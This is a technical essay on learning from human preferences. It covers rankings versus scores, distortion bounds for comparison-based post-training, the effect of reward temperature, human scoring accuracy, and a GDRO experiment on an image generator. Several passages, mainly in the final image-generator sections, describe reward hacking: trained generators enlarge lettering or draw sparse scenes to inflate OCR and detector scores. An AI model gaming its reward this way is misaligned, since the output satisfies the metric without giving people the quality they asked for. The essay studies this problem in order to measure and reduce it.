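Having only rankings need not do much harm if the goal itself depends only on order. Gravin, Sun and Tang (2022), in *Online Ordinal Problems*, study tasks such as the game of googol, in which a player turns over slips of paper one at a time and tries to stop at the largest number. For any such task and any ε > 0, they construct inputs on which seeing the numbers improves the result by a factor of at most 1 + ε. However, the construction needs an astronomically large range of numbers. With two slips and numbers from 1 to 10, a player who uses the numbers can win at least 55% of the time, against 50% for one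 who uses only their order. In generative modelling, the closest thing to an ordinal goal is the win rate, which measures how often one model's output beats another's, but not by how much.

### When prompts compete

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a model as a router. Pretraining gives the model m strategies for producing answers, and later training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. The paper justifies this simplification with evidence that later training mostly reinforces abilities a model already has, such as the finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. The router sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories, and all prompts in a category get the same strategy or the same random mix of strategies.

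The simplest case, which follows an example in their paper, has one category with three prompts. The model must use the same strategy for all three.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

A wins on two of the three prompts, but C has the higher mean because A fails completely on the third. If C scored only 0.1 on the third prompt, every comparison would be the same, but C's mean would be 0.63 and A would be the better choice. No method can distinguish these two cases from the order alone, however many comparisons it gets. Testing by win rate would not reveal that choosing A is a mistake in the first case either, since A beats C on most prompts.

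Zhao and colleagues treat this as an election. Each prompt is a voter who ranks the strategies, and training has to choose a winner. C is a compromise candidate, which does well on every prompt without coming first on any. Their version of the example adds a third strategy, which comes first on the third prompt. They cite earlier work showing that the standard method of fitting a reward model to comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. A gets four points, C three and the third strategy two, so the Borda count elects A although C has the highest total score. If the router has several categories, each is like an electoral district, and training has to draw the boundaries as well as choose the winners.

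Voting theorists measure the damage by *distortion*, the average score of the best available choice divided by the average score of the choice made. In the example, choosing A gives a distortion of 1.35. Zhao and colleagues prove that distortion can be much higher (Theorem 3.3). For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, some way of scoring the outputs gives a distortion of at least order √m. This holds even if the method can request unlimited comparisons during training and the judge never makes a mistake. It also holds if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the strategies for each prompt. The main condition is that there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories.

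A case with 100 strategies and a single category shows how the proof works. We divide the prompts into ten equal groups, with strategy 1 ranked first for every prompt in group 1, strategy 2 for every prompt in group 2, and so on. Whatever mix of strategies the trained model uses, at least one of these ten top-ranked strategies gets a probability of 10% or less. Suppose it is strategy 7. We then choose scores that fit the rankings but make the low probability of strategy 7 as harmful as possible. For prompts in group 7, strategy 7 scores close to 1 and every other strategy scores close to 0. For all other prompts, each of the 100 strategies scores about 0.01, with tiny differences to produce the right order. The trained model's average score is then at most about 0.019, while a model that always used strategy 7 would average about 0.109, nearly six times as much.

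With several categories, the model might avoid this result by putting each group of prompts in its own category. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues show that the prompts can be divided into groups so that, however the model draws the categories, every group is spread almost evenly over them. They prove this by showing that a random division has this property with positive probability.

This worst-case result relies on contrived scores, which the proof sets after the method has chosen, specifically to penalise that choice. On a typical task the loss might be small or zero. √m is also hard to estimate for a real model, because nobody knows how to count the model's strategies. The theorem covers consistent judges who only compare, and methods that have scores but use only their order. In the second case, developers can avoid the loss by using the scores themselves.

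*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves a simpler impossibility result that needs no router. No method using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the model that the developer would like best. For example, two models might differ on just two prompts, with one model better on the first and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so the method returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

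The proof does not show how large the loss is, and it applies only when the method cannot combine the better response from each model. The paper restricts the choice to models that the network can represent and that stay close to the pretrained one. A KL penalty can therefore prevent this combination even in a very large network, because it limits the policy's total drift, and more drift on some prompts leaves less for others. The result applies to the same two situations as Theorem 3.3, since it assumes that the comparisons reveal only which response is better.

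The paper offers some evidence that such trade-offs occur in practice. During a DPO run, the average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of them ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of those increases may reflect poor generalisation, which better data or a longer run might fix. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often trade-offs between prompts occur.

Other work applies voting theory with annotators as the voters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the distortion that results when a policy has to stay close to a reference policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that training towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average, has the lowest possible worst-case distortion among rules that use only anonymous Bradley-Terry comparisons. The losses in this work come from disagreement between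 people, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat the prompts as the voters, so there can be a loss even if all annotators agree.

### Backtracking as a compromise candidate

Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is a real example of a compromise candidate. When a language model checks and revises its work, it often wastes the reader's time on easy questions, but the checking can keep it from failing on hard ones. The model cannot reliably predict which questions need it.

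The researchers tested how a judge treats backtracking, using 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. They generated ten answers per question with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and selected two correct ones, one with backtracking and one without. Under standard labelling instructions, another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, chose the direct answer in 78% of the MATH pairs and 52% of the LiveBench pairs, and the backtracking answer in 22% and 41%. With a brief instruction to choose the better response, it chose the direct answer in 94% and 70%. The backtracking answers in these pairs were long, but the judge also chose the direct answer in most comparisons when the researchers used the shortest correct answer of each kind.

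Because both answers were correct, the experiment shows only the small losses that backtracking suffers when it is unnecessary, like C's losses on the first two prompts. It doesn't measure the other half of the argument, how often backtracking corrects a wrong answer, and the researchers did not train a model on these preferences. A checker that marks only the final answer would score both responses equally and so would not discourage backtracking.

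### How the temperature decides between A and C

The softmax target from the previous section can favour either strategy, depending on τ. Suppose each prompt has a group of two outputs, one from A and one from C. The difference between A's target share and C's is

tanh((r(A) − r(C)) / (2τ))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. The model has to use the same strategy on all three prompts, so the differences add up.

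| Signal for A over C | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Sum | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.70 | C |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.72 | −0.52 | C |
| Softmax, τ = 0.05 | +0.76 | +0.76 | −1.00 | +0.52 | A |
| Ranking only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | A |

The switch happens at a τ of about 0.09. Below that, the two small gaps have grown to more than half the size of the large one, which cannot grow further because the tanh has levelled off. At its usual temperature of 0.05, GDRO therefore favours A. That is the wrong choice if the scores are exact and the goal is the highest average, but it may be right if the scores come from a reward model that misjudged the third prompt.

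The effect persists to the end of training. The optimum derived in the previous section, where the implicit rewards match r/τ up to a constant, requires a model that can treat each prompt separately. Here the implicit rewards of A and C must differ by the same amount on every prompt, and the loss is lowest when A's share under the model equals the average of its three target shares. Suppose the reference policy uses A and C equally often and β is 0.1. The trained model then uses C 97% of the time when τ is 0.5, and A 97% of the time when τ is 0.05. Trained on rankings alone, it uses A 99.9% of the time. Even this last optimum is finite because the rankings differ between prompts. A's implicit reward ends up 0.69 above C's, whereas under a single strict ranking the gap would grow without limit.

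GRPO also favours A in these groups, even though it uses the scores. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of +1 and −1, so A gets +1 on two prompts and −1 on one. Larger groups have the same problem if every output comes from A or C. Subtracting the mean without dividing would favour C, because the advantages would then reflect the size of the score gaps.

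Adding a third strategy, B, can lead GRPO to favour the compromise, C. Suppose B scores 0.0, 0.0 and 1.0 on the three prompts, and each group has one output from each strategy. Summed over the prompts, GRPO's advantages are about 0.2 for A, 1.8 for C and −2.0 for B, so C gets the strongest push. On the first two prompts, B's low score makes the gap between A and C relatively small. Evenly spaced ranks lose this information and still favour A. GRPO discards the absolute size of the gaps, but in this example the relative spacing within groups is enough to identify the compromise because the scores are spread equally widely on all three prompts.

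### Whether noisy choices can supply the gaps

Defenders of comparisons reasonably reply to the impossibility results that real judges are inconsistent, so the frequencies of their choices can reveal the gaps. Earlier papers had proved that these frequencies are enough to learn the best policy if the choice probabilities follow the standard Bradley-Terry model, and Zhao and colleagues accept this.

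Chayti and colleagues give a simple way to recover a gap from such choices. The judge compares the same two outputs repeatedly until the answer changes. If one output won k times in a row before its first loss, its estimated lead is τ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), where τ sets how noisy the judge is. A run of three wins gives an estimate of 1.83τ. A single estimate may be far off, but the method is exactly right on average. It fails if the judge always picks the same output, because the answer never changes.

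It also needs many comparisons when the judge is nearly consistent. The expected number is three when the outputs are equally good, about four when they are τ apart and about 149 when they are 5τ apart. In the example, an estimate for the third prompt, where C leads by 0.9, would take about seven comparisons if the judge's τ were 0.5 and about 66 million if it were 0.05. If C won about 165 comparisons in a row, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that this gap is larger than the other two combined, though not to estimate its size.

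Noise can even help a method that only counts wins. A Bradley-Terry judge's choice probabilities equal the softmax shares, so the noisier judge (τ = 0.5) gives C about 59% of all votes across the three prompts, while the more consistent judge (τ = 0.05) gives A about 59%. The more consistent judge would therefore lead to a worse model here, unless the method first converted the win rates back into gaps.

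The first objection to relying on noise is that the frequency of a choice may not reflect its importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Judges would choose the corrected response almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would infer similar reward gaps. The frequencies here measure how easily judges can see the difference. This seems to be the most serious objection, because collecting more comparisons would only measure the wrong quantity more accurately.

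Inferring the gaps also requires knowing how they affect the choice probabilities, and the wrong formula can undo the benefit. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an output's chance of winning is proportional to its score instead of the exponential of its score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the better output a 90% chance of winning, and so do scores of 0.009 and 0.001. We can therefore infer the ratio of the scores from the choices, but not whether the prompt matters at all. The distortion can be of order m, up to logarithmic factors (Theorem 3.4). It can exceed the √m of the noiseless theorem because the scores for a prompt no longer have to add up to 1, so some prompts can matter far more than others.

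The standard model avoids this problem because judges' choices determine the differences in reward, leaving only a harmless constant unknown for each prompt. The problem would return if judges were more careful on some prompts than on others, because each prompt's rewards would then also have an unknown multiplier, and a gap of one unit would mean different things on different prompts.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) removes part of this objection with methods that learn a policy even when the formula that links gaps to choices is unknown. The proofs assume that the model can represent the best policy. The router in the example cannot, because the best policy would treat the third prompt differently from the other two. The guarantee therefore doesn't seem to cover cases where prompts compete.

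Finally, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that most datasets compare each pair only once, which cannot reveal how often one item is preferred to the other. A reward model can probably recover some of this information by pooling comparisons of similar pairs, but the gaps then depend on which pairs it treats as similar. All of these arguments apply when developers rebuild scores from noisy comparisons, so they don't affect the theorems that assume no noise.

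### How many scores repair the loss

A few scores may be enough to remove most of the distortion. Zhao and colleagues use a result from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), which studies elections where voters rank m candidates and then answer questions about the numerical values they assign to them. With on the order of log² m questions per voter, the distortion stays below a constant however many candidates there are. The analogue in training is on the order of log² m scores per prompt, in addition to the rankings.

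The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that, for rules that do not randomise, asking each voter only one question reduces the distortion from order m² to order m, and asking on the order of log m questions reduces it to √m. These results do not require each voter's scores to add up to the same total, so they apply even when some prompts matter more than others.

How many scores this avoids depends on m, the number of strategies. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, log² m is about 11 for ten strategies, so scoring all ten would require fewer scores. For a thousand strategies it is about 99, and for a million about 400. The number of scores therefore falls only if a model has many distinct strategies, which is also when the worst-case loss from rankings is largest.

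Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling judges to declare a tie unless one response is clearly better. In the example, this would turn the first two prompts into ties, leaving C as the winner on the third. This works by adding rough information about the size of the gap between responses. They expect it to help only on a narrow set of tasks, where a rough standard of success is enough, because it also hides small improvements that might add up over many prompts.

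Any scores used for the repair have to mean the same thing on every prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that ordinary five-point ratings do not, since a response rated 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one rated 1. It proposes asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. It proves that a reward model fitted to these amounts will identify the developer's preferred model if there are enough answers to cover every prompt and pair of responses. The proof assumes that the amounts are accurate and that value is proportional to money. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* likewise assumes that voters answer every question about values accurately.

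## Studies of people who compare and people who score

The repairs in the previous section depend on people being able to score what they see accurately. If they can't, asking for scores may produce worse data than asking for comparisons. Although any set of scores can be turned into a ranking, people may make different errors when they score than when they compare.

### The same questions in two formats

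In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven experiments with 100 workers each and randomly gave every worker one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs. The other paired the same questions and asked which had the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

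*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) appears to report the same experiments, with some different figures. The table gives the error rates from both papers. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Comparing (2014) | Scoring (2014) | Comparing (2015) | Scoring (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
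| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks according to the first paper, and in six according to the second. So people do not seem to compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. But the advantage is small for taglines and search results, the tasks most like judging a generator's outputs. Workers also compared faster than they scored in every task, often in about half the time, but part of this saving may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

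For three of the tasks, the researchers also estimated the true values from the pooled answers of five random workers. Comparisons gave a more accurate order than scores in all three. They also gave more accurate values for city distances, with a mean squared error of 0.17 against 0.33, but the two formats were nearly equal for spelling mistakes (0.36 and 0.35), and the difference for piano notes was within the sampling error. The researchers stretched every estimate to the true range before measuring its error, which gave the comparisons a scale they otherwise lack.

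Comparing beat scoring most clearly on city distances, but this result is also the least trustworthy. Both papers report that the pooled scores had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true order, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. This fits the error rate in the 2014 paper but is hard to reconcile with the 20% error rate in the 2015 paper, unless the consecutive questions were much easier to order than the rest.

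### How much less noisy a comparison has to be

A comparison provides at most one bit of information and a score can provide more, so the format with fewer errors per judgement is not necessarily better. Shah and colleagues (2015) work out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for this difference. They assume that a score equals an item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σc. A comparison shows only which of two items is better after normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to the difference between their true qualities. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. They then study the minimax error, the smallest average squared error that any estimation method can guarantee whatever the true qualities are.

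With equal numbers of judgements, comparing has the lower minimax error if

b × σ² < σc²

The factor b depends on how widely the qualities are spread relative to σ, but not on the number of items or judgements. Once there are enough judgements for the theory to apply, collecting more never changes which format is better. Shah and colleagues (2014) therefore recommend measuring the noise of both formats on a few items with known answers and choosing comparison if its noise is low enough.

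The proof only gives bounds on b, so it remains unclear how low is "low enough". With the constants from the 2014 paper and qualities between −σ and σ, b could be anything from about 0.00002 to 10,000. Comparing is then certain to beat scoring only if scores are about a hundred times as noisy as comparisons. The real threshold is probably much lower. In the 2015 simulations, which used the same spread, the factor stayed between 0 and 9, and a b of 9 would require scores to be three times as noisy.

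For items of nearly equal quality, the usual large-sample formula gives a b of π/4, or about 0.79. If people did compare items by silently scoring both, σ² would be twice σc², and scoring would be more accurate. Comparing would be more accurate only if it reduced σ² by more than 36% from that level. But if a comparison takes half as long as a score, judges can make twice as many in the same time, which halves b and makes comparing more accurate even with no reduction in noise. For items that are far apart in quality, b grows, because nearly every judge gives the same answer and more comparisons add little information about the size of the gap.

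### Experts judging text and pictures

Two studies from 2026 used tasks closer to judging a generator's work than estimating ages and distances is. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared about half of all possible pairs within each category. They agreed more on the rankings from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.80 against 0.70 for ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

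In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge a language model's answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers instructed the model to write answers at three quality levels. The lawyers either compared the answers in pairs or scored them against a rubric, an expert's list of criteria. Comparisons favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 67% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

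Much of this advantage may come from length, since the better answers were usually longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers compare the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing is associated with length. Without it, the 67% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result. Longer legal answers can be better, so this is not necessarily a bias. The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the differences between the answers, because about three quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A single overall score might have done better.

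None of these four papers trained a generator on the judgements, so they can't show which format produces a better generator. They measure how well judgements recover the order or quality of a fixed set of items. Such tests can't reveal reward hacking. If judges slightly overvalue length, a ranking of existing answers may still be mostly right, but a generator trained on it may write longer and longer answers. Agreement between judges doesn't protect against this, because they may share the same bias. Yang and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each kind of judgement, but leave this to others.

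### Asking how much better

Developers can also keep the easier task of comparing two outputs and ask people how much better the preferred one is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* collected more than 25,000 such judgements of pairs of chatbot responses from five labellers, using the payment question from the previous section. For some judgements, labellers instead gave the improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to correct for labellers who gave larger amounts overall.

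The labellers reported that stating an amount added only 6–10% to the time for each comparison. On a small shared set, they agreed with each other about 67% of the time. This figure probably measures agreement on which response they preferred, so it doesn't show whether their amounts matched. Each judgement in the training data came from a single labeller.

The researchers then trained models with a variant of DPO called CDPO. Its loss is the squared difference between the gap in the two responses' implicit rewards and the stated amount of money, so doubling that amount should double the gap.

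In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, and training could only change the mix of the two models. Labellers judged the responses to each prompt and also said which model they preferred overall. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. This is direct evidence that using strength of preference helps when better responses to some prompts mean worse responses to others. However, the researchers had piloted several versions and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

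The second experiment replaced people with a reward model. CDPO used the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, while DPO used only their order. CDPO reached a 50% higher average score, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The experiment tested only scores without human error, and the reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the labellers' judgements.

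| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first four rows show how often, on held-out pairs, the model's implicit reward was higher for the response the labeller preferred. CDPO was better on the pairs labellers valued most and worse on style, as its designers intended. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the results depended heavily on β, the KL coefficient. In the first row, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 gave 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO, while raising it to 0.25 gave 34% for both.

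All three experiments changed both the loss and the signal. CDPO sets a finite target for the gap between two responses and DPO does not, so some of CDPO's advantage could come from the finite target alone. The squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues would be a fairer baseline, because it also has a finite target but uses only which response ranked higher.

### Slightly better and much better

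A short scale is a cheaper way to record how strongly people prefer one response to another. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of chatbot responses, grade each comparison from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers have often converted such grades into numbers chosen by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a reward score lead of 3 points for a "significantly better" response and 1 point for a "slightly better" one.

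In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that scores both responses. They also learn from the data the thresholds that divide the possible score differences into seven intervals, one for each grade. Training raises the probability of the grade that the annotator gave. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a model trained this way on HelpSteer2 ranked 282 pairs wrongly, 35% fewer than the 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, which ignored the grades.

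Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of an error, measured as the lead the model gave the wrong response, fell by 87%. That figure is hard to interpret because the two models' scores have no common unit. Their method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's scores. Most of their other tests compare ways of using grades, so they do not measure what the grades add. In those tests, their best method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of model and dataset.

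One of their robustness tests suggests that a model can learn the order about as well from rough grades as from accurate ones. They randomly moved every grade in the training data one step up or down, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% with these altered grades and 84.3% with the original ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the method tolerates noise.

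Labels for individual responses also seem to add little. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) added the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to comparisons, which raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The paper sets aside a fourth benchmark, RewardBench, because of contaminated data. With it included, average accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models. Both papers tested only reward models, mainly on whether they choose the right response. Such tests would miss most of the benefit to a generator if grades mainly improve the gaps between scores.

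### Why a reward model's order is more reliable than its gaps

When developers fit a reward model to plain comparisons, each label shows which of two scores should be higher, but they have to infer the size of the gap from a choice model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that this inference is sound if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreement about values.

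The choice of formula changes the size of the score gaps but not which option scores higher. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to D 99.9% of the time. C's lead over D is 3.1 times as large as A's lead over B under the Bradley-Terry model, but only 2.4 times as large under the Thurstone model.

A single careless judgement can also change a large gap a great deal without affecting the order. Under Bradley-Terry, an output that wins 98 of 100 comparisons has an estimated lead of 3.9, which rises to 4.6 with 99 wins and becomes infinite with 100. Grades alone don't keep the gaps finite. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if their model can fit every grade in the training data, it has no finite optimum either, unless a penalty limits the thresholds.

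Zhao, Lin and colleagues used two standard methods to turn the same comparisons of paintings into scores from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. When they anchored both methods to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the average difference fell to 0.16. Some of that improvement is automatic, because anchors pull both methods towards the same values, but the test shows how much the scores can depend on the fitting method.

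*ResponseRank* (2025) found that, on synthetic data with known true values, Bradley-Terry reward models consistently learned something about the strength of preferences, so the gaps between their scores are not pure noise. The paper describes this information as indirect and potentially weak. Adding other signs of strength, such as how long people took to choose, gave better estimates.

Errors in the gaps between reward scores matter most at a low reward temperature. At a τ of 0.05, an output that scores 0.1 higher than another gets 7.4 times its share of the target. If the reward model doubles that gap by mistake, the higher-scoring output gets 55 times the share. Doubling τ would correct the error if the model had doubled every gap. If it exaggerates some gaps and understates others, no single τ can correct them all. Rankings avoid these errors but discard whatever the reward model has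 correctly learned about the gaps.

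## A temperature experiment on an image generator

Wang and colleagues presented GDRO at CVPR 2026, a large computer vision conference. They used it to train an image generator four times, changing only the reward temperature, and one of the runs used only the order of the images. Programs scored the images, so the errors people make when they score or compare don't affect the result, though the programs make errors of their own.

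### Training on stored images

The generator is FLUX.1-dev, a flow model from Black Forest Labs. Its starting noise determines the final image, which is a problem for GRPO, which needs a probability for each generation step. Liu, Liu and colleagues solved this in *Flow-GRPO* (2025) by adding fresh noise at every step. Their method also needs new images from the current policy throughout training, and generating them takes up most of the computing time. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, each training step had a batch of 576, in groups of 24. If 576 is the number of images, 160 training steps need about 92,000 new images.

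GDRO generates all its images before training starts. The model makes 16 images for each prompt, a program scores them, and training draws its groups from this store. The implicit reward comes from the model's prediction errors, so it doesn't matter how an image was made. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks exploration. If all 16 images for a prompt misspell the text, training can only favour the least bad one.

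They used two tasks. In the first, the prompt describes a scene with some lettering, such as a superhero's cape embroidered with "cape crusader", and an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the result. The usual score for this task, as Liu and colleagues define it, is

max(1 − edits / length of the target text, 0)

where the edits are the single-character changes needed to turn the recognised text into the target. "Cape crusader" has 12 letters, so each wrong letter costs 0.083. The second task is GenEval, where a detector checks the number, colours and positions of the requested objects. Liu and colleagues give partial credit here as well, so a picture with two of the four requested giraffes scores 0.5.

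### Protecting the best image

GDRO's extra loss term for the best image in each group might seem unnecessary, since the rest of the loss already favours that image. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, explain why the favoured image can still get worse. Training on a pair lowers the prediction error on the winner and raises it on the loser, but both changes go through the same parameters. Let g₁ be the gradient of the winner's error and g₂ the gradient of the loser's. A small step of size η changes the winner's error by about

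−η × (|g₁|² − g₁·g₂)

The first term is the improvement from training on the winner, and the second is the side effect of pushing the loser away. The winner gets worse whenever g₁·g₂ is larger than |g₁|². For example, if the loser's gradient is twice as long as the winner's and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the side effect is 1.2 times the improvement.

Two pictures for the same prompt often have similar content, so their gradients probably point in similar directions. The imbalance can also grow during training. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the model's prediction is proportional to the remaining error, so it shrinks as the model predicts the winner better and grows as it predicts the loser worse. When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the image version of DPO, the errors on winners and losers both rose, even though the gap between them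 widened as intended. *PrefPI* (2026) describes the same risk and reports that capping the losers' contribution and regularly updating the reference policy together made training much more stable.

Whole rankings have the same problem. In a strict ranking of eight images, the first push is +0.88 on the best image and −1.72 on the worst, so the images at the bottom strongly influence the update. Fu and colleagues weaken the loser's gradient whenever it would harm the winner. Wang and colleagues add their term for the best image, and report that without it training collapses and produces images that score well but look bad.

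This term depends only on which image is best, so a method that has rankings but no scores can use it. But it also resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the best image of each group, which can improve a model without any comparison. Part of the gain in every GDRO run, including the one on rankings alone, may therefore come from imitating good images. A run with only this term would show how much of the gain comes from imitation.

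### Why the raw score misleads

An OCR program can score the text in a picture too low or too high. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it gave a picture only 0.50, which they consider inconsistent with how people see the text. Flow-GRPO learned to avoid such low scores by making the lettering bigger and straighter, which raised the score to 1.0 but made the text dominate the picture. In another picture, a map became a giant banner and lost all its map features. According to *TextPecker* (2026), OCR models also tend to recover the intended word from malformed letters and skip badly distorted regions, so faulty text can get a high score. Some scoring rules are even more lenient. The one in *ReCAST* (2026) gives full marks whenever the target appears anywhere in the recognised text, regardless of what other text is in the picture.

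Wang and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement by showing 21 people 20 sets of four images, one each from the original FLUX.1, two stages of Flow-GRPO training and GDRO. People mostly declared a tie between the three trained models when asked which image had the most accurate text, although the models' OCR scores differed. On overall quality and fit to the prompt, GDRO and the original model were rated about equally, and both clearly beat Flow-GRPO. The study is small, but it suggests that the highest OCR scores reflect little improvement that people can see.

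To track this during training, they combined the task score r with ratings from UnifiedReward, a learned model that rates pictures from 1 to 5 for fit to the prompt, coherence and style. With u as the average rating, the *corrected score* is

r × (u − 3) + 0.2

The 0.2 only shifts the curves on the chart. The average for GenEval leaves out the fit to the prompt, because it rose along with the reward hacking. GenEval prompts only name a few objects, so a flat drawing of the right objects on an empty background fits them perfectly.

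None of the methods trained on UnifiedReward's ratings, so a rise in them is better evidence of quality than a rise in the task score. However, subtracting 3 makes the corrected score very sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Late in Flow-GRPO's training on text, the average rating was 3.29, compared with 3.43 for the original model. That drop is small on a five-point scale, but it reduces the factor u − 3 by about 31%. Subtracting 1, the bottom of the scale, would also change the ranking, putting this late stage of Flow-GRPO ahead of GDRO by 2.19 to 2.11 (without the added 0.2). Comparisons at equal task scores avoid this problem, because the model with the better ratings then wins whatever the formula subtracts. Wang and colleagues say that the corrected score reflects the trend of reward hacking but can't measure it precisely.

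### GDRO against online methods

The table gives the main results. DanceGRPO is another adaptation of GRPO to image generators. The ratings shown are averages of the UnifiedReward ratings used to calculate the corrected score.

| Task | Model | Task score | Rating | Corrected score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | FLUX.1, untrained | 0.584 | 3.43 | 0.449 | – |
| Text | Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.40 | 0.548 | 59.7 |
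| Text | Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.29 | 0.481 | 149.1 |
| Text | DanceGRPO, step 200 | 0.872 | 3.39 | 0.541 | 74.7 |
| Text | DPO, step 300 | 0.816 | 3.41 | 0.534 | collapse |
| Text | GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.42 | 0.570 | 29.6 |
| GenEval | FLUX.1, untrained | 0.618 | 3.43 | 0.465 | – |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO, step 680 | 0.852 | 3.32 | 0.476 | 250.3 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO, step 920 | 0.893 | 3.30 | 0.464 | 340.0 |
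| GenEval | DanceGRPO, step 800 | 0.855 | 3.33 | 0.483 | 294.5 |
| GenEval | DPO, step 200 | 0.649 | 3.30 | 0.416 | collapse |
| GenEval | GDRO, step 700 | 0.852 | 3.37 | 0.515 | 68.4 |

GDRO reached a text score of 0.87 in about half of Flow-GRPO's computing time, and a GenEval score of 0.85 in about 27% of it. At those scores, its pictures were rated slightly higher. On the text task, the advantage is only 0.02, and GDRO's corrected score of 0.570 seems a little too high, since the published ratings and formula give 0.565. GDRO still comes first with the lower figure. Its corrected score eventually stops rising, so the method slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

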